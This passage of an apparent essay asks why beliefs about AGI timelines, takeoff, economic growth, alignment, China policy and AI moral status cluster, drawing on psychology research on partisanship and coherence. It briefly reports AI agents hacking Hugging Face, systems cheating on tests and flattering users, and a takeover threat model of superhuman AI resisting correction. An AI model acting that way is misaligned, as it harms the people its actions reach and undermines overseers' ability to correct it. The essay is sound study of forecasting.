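| Questions right | Different sets of answers | People giving each set, with one root | People giving each set, with independent questions |
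|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 266 | 47 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 21 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 59 | 4 |

If the questions are independent, the number of people who hold each set of answers falls steadily from the completely correct set to the completely wrong one. But if the answers all depend on one root belief, the number falls and then rises again, so the population has two opposed clusters. Hedden's model assumes that independent thinkers get each question right or wrong separately, so he needs opinion leaders and followers to produce the second cluster.

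The mistaken cluster is also cone-shaped, with 59 people at the centre and 25 at each neighbouring set. Hedden suggests that a cone is a sign of independent thinking. That would be right here, but it wouldn't help anyone find the truth, because the people in the wrong cluster have thought just as independently as those in the right one.

Joshi concedes that opponents' errors are no longer mysterious if they all come from one mistake. But a member of either cluster can't be much more confident in her package than in its root. In this example, the chance of getting at least five of the six questions right is 45%, and nearly all of that comes from cases where the root is right.

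### Which links in the AGI package hold

Three claims about AI could plausibly underlie the package of short-timeline beliefs. The first is that scaling present methods with more data and computing power will produce broadly capable AI. The second is that AI can automate AI research. The third is that intelligence is the main limit on economic change, so a large supply of cheap intelligence would transform the economy quickly.

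The table marks a link as strong if learning that the root is true should change the probability of the belief by tens of percentage points. A link is weak if the change should be smaller, or if it depends on a further premise disputed by people who accept the root.

| Belief | Scaling yields general competence | AI can automate AI research | Intelligence is the main limit on economic change |
|---|---|---|---|
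| AGI will arrive early | Strong | Strong | None |
| Takeoff will be fast | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Economic growth will eventually jump | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Alignment is technically hard | Weak | Weak | None |
| The United States should take a hard line on China | Weak | Weak | None |
| AI systems have moral status | None | None | None |

These verdicts are judgements, and some are closer than others.

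**Arrival date.** If scaling is enough, the date depends mainly on how much computing power AGI needs and how quickly companies can add it. In a 2025 podcast with his colleague Barnett, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, roughly estimated a 20–25% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030 if this view of progress was basically right, and about 15% overall. If he gives the view even odds, the 25% figure implies a chance of only about 5% if it is wrong. That is a big difference, but someone who accepts the view can still think that AGI needs far more computing power than anyone will have by 2030.

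Automating AI research would also bring the date forward, because the remaining research would take less time. People impressed by AI's progress in programming can still doubt that this automation will happen soon, because research needs new ideas, and checking them is often hard. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a forecast only for software engineering tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years or decades. For 90% reliability, the forecast is closer to hours or days.

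**Speed of takeoff.** Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The short camp expects it to be fast because of recursive self-improvement. Erdil mainly objects that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips and data. He doubts that even a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and foreseen how well it would work. They would have needed to run experiments on hardware that didn't exist yet.

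Erdil's own figures still imply a strong link. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster without much growth in computing power. Erdil thinks such an acceleration is about as likely as not if his objections fail, which implies that he gives them roughly a one-in-five chance of failing. He and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether research can speed up without more chips and data, and much less about what would follow if it could.

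Believing in scaling is only a weak reason to expect a fast takeoff, because companies have to build the chips. The claim about economic change is a little more relevant, because someone who thinks clever reasoning can replace slow trial and error in business will probably think the same about research laboratories.

**Economic growth.** In the same podcast, Matthew Barnett was 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap enough to run, would make the economy grow by more than 30% a year. His estimate doesn't depend on whether developers build such AI by scaling or in some other way. The two technical roots therefore bear much more on when growth might jump than on whether it ever will.

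People with opposite views of what limits the economy can both expect AI to cause explosive growth. If intelligence is the main limit, growth should jump soon after AGI. Erdil doesn't think intelligence is the main limit, but he also expects explosive growth. He argues that mathematics is only one of many inputs to new technology, so automating mathematicians would leave hundreds of bottlenecks in place. He expects growth to come when AI does ordinary work throughout the economy and people reinvest the output in more chips and factories.

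A belief in scaling can support either view of how hard alignment is, depending on what else one believes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI trained with methods like today's would have alien preferences and kill everyone. They compare training to evolution, which produced creatures with tastes nobody could have predicted. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers using the same methods can expect to get roughly the behaviour they train for, because training adjusts every parameter of the network directly, whereas evolution could adjust only the genome.

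The root belief about AI research affects beliefs about risk through the expected speed of takeoff. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many stages where it can cause trouble but can't take over, which would give developers time to find and correct faults. They say OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept fixing problems in released versions. A very fast takeoff would leave little time for this. But Yudkowsky and Soares think even the link between takeoff speed and risk is weak, because time alone won't help. They compare superhuman AI to captive dragons, which will burn their owners once fully grown, however slowly they mature.

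All of OpenAI's improvements came from systems that couldn't have resisted correction, so they are limited evidence about systems that could. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One side can treat this as a fault to learn from and the other as an early warning, and neither side's argument relies on a date for AGI's arrival.

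**Policy towards China.** If AGI is coming soon, relations with China are more urgent. If progress depends on scaling, it also depends on chips, which gives the United States a reason to restrict their export. If AI research will soon be automated, a lead of a few months could be decisive. That gives each side a reason to race, but also a reason to negotiate a limit on racing, because losing would be so harmful. The choice between racing and negotiating depends much less on these beliefs than on whether one thinks China would keep an agreement, whether anyone could verify it, and how dangerous the technology is.

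**Moral status.** To have moral status is to matter for one's own sake, as people and probably many animals do. Whether AI systems are conscious or have interests of their own doesn't follow from any of the three roots, because all of them concern what AI can do. A short timeline makes the question more urgent but doesn't make any answer more likely. Barnett expects AI systems to help shape culture and politics instead of remaining tools. This might be a reason to give them some legal rights, such as the right to own property, but it wouldn't show that they have moral status, since companies have that right and no one thinks companies can suffer.

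No root has a strong link to more than two of the six beliefs. The first three beliefs in the table form a reasonable cluster, and the last three are at most loosely tied to it. In the six-belief example, the root made a difference of 0.6 to every belief, so any two had a correlation of 0.375. If it had made a difference of only 0.1 to one of them, the correlation formula gives about 0.06 between that belief and each of the others, which is hard to notice without a large survey. Two beliefs with links that weak would have had a correlation of about 0.01. A strong correlation between early timelines and a hard line on China would therefore need some other explanation, such as shared loyalties or a root missing from the table.

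### Epoch's combination of views

A set of views that developed around Epoch combines long timelines and a slow takeoff with explosive growth later on and optimism about alignment. It also includes worries about over-regulation and hawkishness towards China, and sympathy for the idea that AI systems could be sentient and deserve rights. If every belief in a camp's package depended on the same underlying model, sensible people would rarely hold half of each package like this.

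Erdil shows how the first few of these views fit together. He estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do remotely, and treats AI revenue of that size as a sign that AI has automated those jobs. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate, but he thinks such growth is unlikely to last. Internet companies doubled their combined revenue every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, have doubled it at most twice since. He allows for a similar but milder slowdown in AI, which gives him a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated and a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less.

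He reaches a similar date from estimates of computing power. Computers are perhaps a billion times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the human brain when it first takes over the hardest work. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year might buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined.

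Explosive growth comes later still, because it requires vast amounts of chips and data that only a heavily automated economy can afford. Erdil's late date and his forecast of explosive growth both follow from the assumption that computing power and real-world data limit AI progress more than a shortage of ideas does. The same assumption implies a gradual takeoff, which gives some support to optimism about alignment. His views are as tightly connected as Anna's, even though they combine the Princeton camp's long timelines with the short-timeline camp's economic expectations.

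Erdil's underlying assumption may be false. Nvidia's growth rate was already falling when he wrote, but he had only about two years of figures, and his example of a lasting slowdown comes from another industry. He also calls his arguments against a purely software-driven acceleration "not very strong".

### One model, two very different dates

Erdil and Barnett agreed on most of this but still disagreed about dates. Erdil's median estimate was that it would take about 35 years before the economy had grown by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Barnett guessed that the gap between his estimate and that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was about as large as his gap with Erdil.

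Barnett's explanation was that they shared an underlying model but had put different numbers into it. Both thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the next ten years than in any later decade, because companies couldn't keep increasing computing power so quickly after that. Both expected AI's main effect to come from ordinary work rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists.

They disagreed, for example, about how many broad abilities AI still lacked. Barnett counted three that AI had acquired in about a decade, namely game playing, language and mathematical reasoning. He thought only two or three might be left, such as acting independently over long periods and controlling robots, in which case AGI could be 10 to 15 years away.

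Erdil replied that the first three abilities had taken a billionfold increase in computing power, or nine orders of magnitude. He expected a little over three more orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for one new ability at the same rate. He also doubted that the list was so short, since each success seemed to reveal another weakness that nobody had worried about. He gave examples from early 2025, when one model had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game and others failed simple puzzles about which of several files contained a password.

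Barnett and Erdil also disagreed about transfer learning, the extent to which training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Language models had transferred better than Barnett expected, and he thought developers would soon fix many of the models' remaining faults. Erdil suspected that developers were fixing failures on individual puzzles without giving the models the common sense that the puzzles require.

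80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes research on AI, lists the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy real-world ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Evidence can settle this question. Erdil said that clear, rapid improvement on a good test of AI's ability to act independently would change his view more than AI companies' fast revenue growth, which had already surprised him.

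Kokotajlo and one of his co-authors also use the same forecasting model, and the AI Futures Project attributes their disagreements to different inputs. For the arrival of an automated coder, one important difference is how far each expects recent progress in coding agents to go. For takeoff, the main difference is how quickly they expect AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, to improve. Two people can therefore share a model and still disagree about the date, or only about what happens after it.

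People who share a model can also change their minds together. When Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder forward in early 2026, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount, as Kokotajlo and colleagues report. We should expect this if new evidence bears on a part of the model they share, but we might also expect it from two people who work together and talk every day.

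These disagreements are good evidence that neither organisation simply imposes a number on its members. They also show that people who share a model don't necessarily agree as closely on dates as is sometimes claimed. Two colleagues who agreed on nearly all the economics had timelines that differed by a factor of about three.

### What has changed since 2025

Erdil's dates were never very precise. In the podcast he expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, but in his essay from around the same time he expected AI to have automated remote work in practice within about 20. AI can't take over remote work before it can do the jobs, so either he had changed his mind quickly or his figures could be wrong by a decade.

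Forecasters have generally moved to earlier dates in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters that includes Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. Everyone in the group who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 made it earlier. Forecasts had also tended to get earlier between 2023 and 2025. Erdil's estimate for AI that could do any remote job fell from about 40 years to about 30 in that period, but Besiroglu moved his date later.

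All three men have since left Epoch for Mechanize, which Besiroglu co-founded to automate work. Fortune reported that the move angered people worried about AI safety. The three remained optimistic about alignment. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues called the case for doom untestable and argued that the most plausible risks are ones that existing systems already show, such as flattery and cheating on tests. They relied on having time to correct mistakes, not on long timelines, so evidence of a sudden takeoff would give them a reason to abandon their position, but a much earlier date for AGI would not by itself.

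The importance of chips and data explains why Erdil expects AGI to arrive late and growth to be explosive. But it has no obvious bearing on the rest of the Epoch combination, which concerns whether AI systems are sentient and whether American policy towards China is too hawkish. People around Epoch may have reached those views through separate arguments, or they may have picked them up from one another.

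## How do people come to hold a package and defend it as a whole?

Ben took his six beliefs about AI from his friends out of loyalty, and if they changed their minds, he would probably change his. But a person with no group to please can also end up with beliefs that fit together better than the evidence warrants. Suppose Clara reads a dozen ambiguous reports about AI and starts to lean towards an early date for AGI. She now finds the reports that suggest an early date slightly more convincing than before, and the others slightly less. By the time she settles on a forecast, almost everything she has read seems to support it.

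These two processes are easy to confuse because both produce people who hold a neat package and resist changes to it. Psychologists have mostly studied them separately, Ben's in voters and Clara's in people playing judges or jurors.

### Party before policy

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported the best-known experiments on loyalty in *Party Over Policy* (2003). He gave American students what looked like a newspaper article about a proposed state welfare programme. In one version, the programme gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, and two years of college tuition. In the other, it gave the family $250 a month and partial medical insurance, for at most a year and a half. No real programme was more generous than the first, and almost none was harsher than the second.

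Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, nearly all with strong views. Half of them read in the article that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the programme, and the other half read that the percentages were reversed. He asked all the students to rate the programme from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Programme and supporters | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating |
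|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh programme with Democratic support to a generous one with Republican support, by about two points. Conservatives preferred the generous programme with Republican support to the harsh one with Democratic support, by about three. In a follow-up without party labels, both groups cared about the content. Liberals rated the generous programme 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31, while a small group of conservatives rated them 3.17 and 4.57.

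The students weren't just being lazy. In another experiment, Cohen showed 31 conservatives both programmes side by side. Those who learned the parties' positions recalled about as many details on average as those who didn't (9.8 and 10.1), and both groups said they had read the article closely. Cohen thinks a party's position changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican who hears that her party supports a job-training scheme would think of useful skills, whereas she might otherwise have thought of money given away. His last experiment supported this, but in the side-by-side experiment the balance of positive and negative thoughts about each programme didn't shift as he had predicted.

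Students also denied that their party had affected them. On a seven-point scale of influence, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 and the views of a typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. We therefore can't learn much about loyalty in AI camps by asking members whether they are loyal.

One unexpected result suggests that loyalty is only part of the explanation. Students rated a programme more highly when its support came from the party one would expect to oppose it. This is sensible, since politicians who go against their usual leanings probably have a reason.

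Cohen's samples were small, and he chose most of his students for being unusually partisan. Nobody seems to have published a preregistered repeat of his experiments, with the design and analysis fixed before data collection. But other researchers have found similar effects. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* recounts that when Barber and Pope (2019) showed people a policy position taken by the president, partisans moved towards it whether it was liberal or conservative. The effect was stronger for Donald Trump than for Barack Obama. The preprint *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* describes four preregistered experiments, each with more than 1,200 people. Conservatives followed their party significantly more than liberals did in only one of them, which used a convenience sample.

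*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which people relied less on their party when they had more information about a policy. Getting people to think harder without giving them information made no measurable difference. Cohen's students followed their party despite having plenty of information, but Tappin and McKay's experiments are the better guide because they were much larger and designed to answer this question. The experiments don't establish people's motives. *Policy over party* (2026), a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, notes that some people may use policy details to form their own opinion while others search them for clues about what their group would think.

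### Does skill with numbers make loyalty worse?

People who forecast AI are much better with numbers than most voters. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that this kind of skill can make group loyalty more harmful. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose friends, or even work, if it differs from her group's. So she gains more from agreeing with her group than from being right, and if she is good at reasoning, she is also good at finding reasons to agree. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

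Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The data favour leaving the rash alone, because 84% of the patients who didn't use the cream got better, compared with 75% of those who did. But 223 is much the largest number in the table, which can make the cream seem effective. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for falling and rising crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured gun control in only one version of the table.

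Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. In the skin-cream version, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. In the gun version, numeracy helped mostly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The gap therefore appeared to be 20 points wider among highly numerate people, but the margin of error was 16 points either way, so the difference could have been as small as 4.

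Most attempts to replicate this extra effect have failed. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's own site, questioned whether an early failed attempt by Ballarini and Sloman was a convincing replication. The later failures are harder to dismiss. The large study reported in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) didn't find the effect, and *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other papers that didn't either.

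*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is probably the strongest of these tests. It used a nationally representative sample and five contentious issues instead of one. Numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics, but people in general were still more accurate when the result suited them.

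Kahan's finding that people read a table better when they like the answer has held up fairly well, but the finding that skilled people are especially prone to this has not. There is therefore little reason to suspect that AI specialists are better than others at fooling themselves. There is also little reason to think their skill makes them immune, because in Stagnaro and colleagues' study, more numerate people were more accurate but still did better when the result was welcome.

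### A package without a party

Clara's case resembles one in an experiment that Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published in 1999. Participants played the judge in a lawsuit. An investor called Smith had posted a message criticising a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. The company then collapsed and sued him. The two sides disagreed about whether the message was true, whether it had caused the collapse and whether Smith had meant harm. They also disagreed about whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper, which can be sued for what it prints, or a telephone system, which only carries messages.

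Before participants heard about the lawsuit, they answered similar questions about a series of separate short stories, and their answers were largely unrelated to one another. For example, those who thought a bulletin board resembled a newspaper were not particularly likely to think that a person like Smith had bad motives. After participants reached a verdict, their answers had shifted to support it and now correlated with one another. Those who found for Quest tended to think that Smith's message was false and harmful, that his motives were bad, and that a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Those who found for Smith tended to think the opposite on every point.

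Participants had no party and no stake in the result. Holyoak and Simon found much of the same shift when they asked people for their views before the final verdict, so participants weren't just justifying a decision they had already made. The researchers explain this with a constraint satisfaction model, in which each belief is connected to others that support or conflict with it, and each connection works in both directions. A belief that Smith meant harm strengthens the case against him, and a stronger case against him makes it seem more likely that he meant harm. The beliefs adjust until they settle into one of two consistent patterns, and a slight early preference can decide which one.

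Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found the same thing using a criminal case in which a man was accused of stealing from his employer. Changing one piece of evidence also moved people's judgements of the other pieces in the same direction, even though the new information was not about them.

Some of this movement is reasonable. If strong new evidence suggests that a man is guilty, then a witness who picked him out was probably right. The mistake is to count the witness again. Suppose a juror starts with even odds, and one solid piece of evidence triples the odds of guilt, giving a probability of 75%. The witness is so uncertain that her testimony should make no difference. But the juror now finds her credible, treats her testimony as doubling the odds, and arrives at

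6 / (6 + 1) ≈ 86%.

The extra 11 points come from counting the solid evidence twice. The lawsuit is a clearer case of error, because Smith's motives do not affect what a bulletin board resembles.

This kind of reasoning counts as motivated coherence only if people want to be consistent. They may, but a mind could produce the same experimental results without that desire. This reasoning should also make people stubborn in a different way than loyalty does. Ben will resist evidence against his package for as long as his friends do. Clara will also resist small pieces of evidence, by reinterpreting each one to fit her other beliefs, but a large enough piece could switch her whole set of beliefs to the opposite pattern.

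### How many people have a package at all?

Both processes require people to have some idea of which opinions go together. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most Americans had very little. He classified people interviewed in 1956 by how they talked about parties and candidates. Only about 2.5% relied on a general principle such as the difference between liberal and conservative, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much or seeming to understand it well. Far more talked about what a party would do for groups such as farmers or workers, or about whether times were good or bad.

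Converse used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts another. In 1958 he compared ordinary citizens with candidates for Congress. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the average connection between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between domestic and foreign issues it was 0.25 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

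He thought logic alone explained little of this. A very small number of people worked out how ideas fitted together, and others learned the resulting packages as bundles. Someone might know that two opinions go together without being able to explain why. The candidates' tidier beliefs could therefore reflect better thinking or simply closer attention to what their party was supposed to believe.

Scholars still disagree about whether a shared principle or loyalty to a side holds a package together. In *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023), the historian Hyrum Lewis and the political scientist Verlan Lewis argue that people join a side and then adopt its positions. They may join because of family, friends or a single issue. On this account, no principle unites the left or the right, and people tell stories afterwards that make it seem as if one does. The Lewises point out that parties often change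 their positions without losing most of their members. For example, many Republicans turned against free trade agreements when Trump did, which is hard to explain if belief in free markets had made them Republicans.

Bryan Caplan, whose work on the public's errors about economics was discussed earlier, thinks shared ideas explain part of the pattern. His theory is that people on the left dislike markets and people on the right dislike the left. A dislike of markets could explain why left-wing parties in many countries, with very different histories, support regulation and high minimum wages. If their positions were arbitrary, we would expect some of these parties to oppose such policies.

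Caplan seems right about these economic positions, and the Lewises about most of the rest. Disliking markets doesn't imply a position on abortion or policing. Even in Caplan's theory, only one side has a root belief, and the other side's package is a reaction to its opponent. One camp's beliefs can similarly depend on a shared model while its critics share only their rejection of that model.

The Lewises' own account allows for something similar within one person. Someone who joins a side because of one well-considered belief has a good reason for that belief but may have no independent reason for any of the others.

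### Loyalty or different starting points?

Much of the research on loyalty faces a serious objection. People in different parties have different loyalties, but they also start with different beliefs about guns, welfare and almost every other topic in these experiments, and an honest person should take those beliefs into account when judging something new.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that gun control reduces crime. She sees a new study and thinks there is an even chance that it is reliable. Reliable studies get the right answer 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. If the study supports her belief, the probability that it is reliable should rise to

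0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62%,

where 0.82 is the chance, given her existing belief, that a reliable study would support it. If the study contradicts her belief, the probability should fall to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26%.

A reader who is 90% sure of the opposite will get the reverse of these figures. The two readers will disagree sharply about the quality of the same study even though neither has done anything wrong.

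Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this objection in a 2020 paper on causal inference in research on political reasoning. Experimenters can randomly assign people to read a welcome or an unwelcome result, but not to be Republicans or Democrats. If Republicans and Democrats respond differently, the cause could be their party or anything that goes with it, including their earlier beliefs. Cohen avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning the party's endorsement. His results therefore show that the endorsement changed people's opinions, but not whether people followed it because they wanted to belong or because they trusted their party's judgement.

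The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised a similar objection to Peter Ditto and colleagues' review of 51 experiments, which had found that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. They argued that it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes, so the experiments might not have measured bias at all.

Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, answer that people's earlier beliefs should affect what they conclude from a study, but not how they rate its quality. Otherwise, people could reject all evidence against their beliefs and never learn anything. Ditto and colleagues had left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes after they read something, because honest updating could too easily explain those results.

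As the example above shows, this distinction is too strict. A reader who can't check a study's methods may reasonably trust it less because its result is surprising. But Ditto and colleagues are right that there is a limit. The reader's confidence in the example should still fall from 90% to about 79%. If she first lowers her trust in the study to 26% and then uses that figure to decide how much the study should change her belief, she repeats the juror's mistake of using her earlier belief twice, and her confidence falls only to about 85%.

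Ditto and colleagues concede that experiments like Cohen's are open to the objection, because someone who knows little about a policy can sensibly rely on a party she trusts. They have better examples, in which people are more likely to accept an unclear mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it is for their own candidate, and judge the same dirty campaign trick to be worse when the other party uses it. It is hard to think of any earlier belief that would justify this. The researchers also asked 401 people about four typical results from bias studies, and over 90% thought each was evidence of bias. This shows how people use the word "bias", but not whether a reader with limited knowledge is being irrational.

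Some recent studies try to separate the effects of earlier beliefs and politics by measuring both, with mixed results. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, people were better at reading welcome data even after the researchers accounted for their earlier beliefs. But in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a preregistered study of 1,000 adults, Yu and Opfer (2024) found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their attitude to the issue but not when they sorted them by political identity. We would expect this if people were defending or relying on an opinion rather than defending a party. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which tested 1,500 Americans, found no sign of politically motivated reasoning about the pandemic.

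In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's beliefs about political questions, gave them a clue of known reliability, and measured their beliefs again. This let them calculate how much an unbiased person's beliefs should have changed. People who did well on a test of careful thinking ended up closer to the correct answer, and the researchers found little evidence that careful thinking increased political bias.

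The evidence that people follow their group's lead is good, but the evidence that they distort data for the group's sake is much weaker. Defenders of the objection don't always mention that people's starting beliefs can themselves come from their group. If Ben got his from his friends, he could update them with perfect honesty for years and still hold a package that depends on whom he happened to meet. Loyalty would have shaped his beliefs before any experiment began, so an experimenter who controlled for those earlier beliefs would remove the effect she was trying to measure.

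### From voters to AI specialists

AI specialists resemble Converse's candidates for Congress more than his ordinary citizens, because they follow the arguments closely and usually know what each camp thinks. We should therefore expect their beliefs to cluster more than the public's do, whether the reason is a shared model or loyalty.

Specialists' knowledge should make them less dependent on cues from their camp, if Tappin and McKay's result applies to them. But it may not help much with new questions. Cohen expected group influence to be strongest when an issue is ambiguous and the group has an obvious interest in it, and news about AI often meets both conditions. When METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its usual rate, few people outside the company could check the estimate. Many specialists must have heard what colleagues they respect thought of it before forming their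 own view, and it may have been rational to give those colleagues' opinions weight.

Kahan's argument about incentives applies only partly to AGI forecasters. A voter faces no consequences for being wrong about the climate, but a forecaster who publishes a date for AGI can embarrass herself in front of her colleagues. Specialists may also face more pressure to conform than voters, who rarely lose their jobs for disagreeing with their party, because a specialist's employer, funders and friends may all belong to one camp. If both pressures matter, loyalty to a camp should most affect beliefs that no event will test soon, such as whether AI systems have moral status, and least affect predictions about next year's benchmarks.

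Experiments on voters average over hundreds or thousands of strangers, so one person's peculiarities hardly matter. But AGI forecasting is such a small field that a single persuasive essay can shape an entire camp. The camps also have nothing like party membership, so the Lewises' theory, which depends on people having a side to join, fits them less well than it fits parties.

Coherence-based reasoning probably applies best to AGI timelines, since it requires no political party, only a lot of ambiguous evidence and a demand for one overall answer. A forecaster who has to turn benchmark scores, revenue figures and programmers' reports into a single median is in much the same position as the judge in the Quest case. But she has more time than Holyoak and Simon's participants, who considered an invented lawsuit, and she has critics who will point out her mistakes.

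A formal forecasting model can keep a forecaster from fitting her inputs to a conclusion, but only if she estimates each input before she sees what date the model produces. If she watches the date move as she adjusts the inputs, she may keep adjusting until it looks right. Each input will then seem to support the date independently, even though the date helped determine the input.

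## Can unrelated beliefs become correlated without a shared model or a motive?

Dora has studied closely whether AI systems will soon do most AI research and has concluded that they will. She knows much less about how hard it would be to control a misaligned system, so she asks two specialists. Emil, who agrees with her about AI research, thinks control would be very hard. Fay, who disagrees with her, thinks it would be fairly easy. Dora decides that Emil is probably the better judge and sides with him on control too.

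She now holds two beliefs from the short-timeline package. She didn't derive the second from the first, and she doesn't want to please Emil, so neither a shared model nor motivated coherence explains why she holds both.

### How distrust spreads to another subject

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén thinks reasoning like Dora's is often rational. Applied to her case, his argument goes like this:

1. Dora believes she is right about AI research, so she must think Fay is wrong about it.
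2. If Fay is wrong, she has reasoned badly or has misleading evidence.
3. Someone who reasons badly about one subject is more likely to reason badly about another, and the same goes for having misleading evidence.
4. Dora therefore has some reason to doubt Fay's opinion about control.
5. Other things being equal, she should trust Fay less than Emil about it.

Dellsén gives the example of a person with misleading evidence about whether humans are changing the climate. That person may well use the same sources to find out whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Even if he uses different ones, he has shown that he sometimes chooses bad sources. The argument is weaker when two subjects have little in common, so a mistake about the climate is little reason to think that someone misunderstands his own finances.

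Fay may have gone wrong through bad luck, but as long as Dora can't rule out a more general fault, she has some reason to distrust Fay. The argument applies well to beliefs about AI, because many people get their views on all these questions from the same essays and podcasts.

It doesn't tell Dora how much to distrust Fay, though, and the answer may be not very much. Suppose half of all specialists are right 80% of the time on any yes-or-no question, and the other half guess. If Dora is certain about AI research, she should give Emil a 68.5% chance of being right on a new question and Fay a 58.6% chance. When the two contradict each other, the probability that Emil is right is

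(0.685 × 0.414) / (0.685 × 0.414 + 0.315 × 0.586) ≈ 61%.

If Dora is only 70% sure about AI research, the figure falls to about 54%.

Her trust in Emil could reasonably grow if they kept agreeing. If she had settled five questions for herself, with certainty, and found Emil right and Fay wrong on all five, she should side with Emil on a sixth with 77% confidence. If she had instead taken four of the answers from Emil, his agreement with her on those four would be no evidence that he is reliable, and her confidence should drop back to 61%. It is easy to count such agreement as evidence by mistake, because after a few years few of us remember which opinions we worked out ourselves and which we took from others.

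Fay can reason the same way about Dora and Emil, so a whole population can split into two camps. Dellsén points to simulations by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which people are more likely to copy a neighbour who already resembles them. Under some assumptions, a community of 10,000 ended up with about two groups on average, with nothing in common. Smaller communities tended to keep more groups. AGI forecasting is a small field, so if the model applies at all, we might expect more than two camps.

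Dellsén also uses the argument to answer Joshi, who doubted that any realistic psychology could make one side wrong about many unrelated subjects. Bad sources could cause such errors without any odd psychology. Trusting one's own side doesn't require believing that it is always right. If a weather forecaster is right 90% of the time, it makes sense to trust him every day, even though he will be wrong on some days.

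This seems a good answer to someone who trusts her side slightly more than the other. It doesn't help someone who is as sure of her second-hand beliefs as of the ones she has researched, and she should be less sure of the second-hand ones. Dellsén doesn't welcome the result for society, because if everyone reasons like Dora, people stop learning from those who disagree with them. Since no individual is being irrational, he thinks the remedy lies in institutions such as the media, not in correcting individuals.

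### Is it reasonable to trust one's own side?

Dora compared two people's answers to a question she had studied. Most people have less evidence about whom to trust, and often know only that a speaker belongs to their side. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), a paper in *Social Epistemology*, defends even this kind of trust as an attempt to get things right. People judge a source by its competence (whether it is likely to know the truth) and its benevolence (whether it is unlikely to mislead them). Members of the same group tend to share interests, so they have less reason to deceive one another.

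They also tend to share values. A voter who wants the state to pay for healthcare can't compare ten schemes for funding prescription drugs, but an expert with the same aims is more likely to recommend the one the voter would choose if she understood them all.

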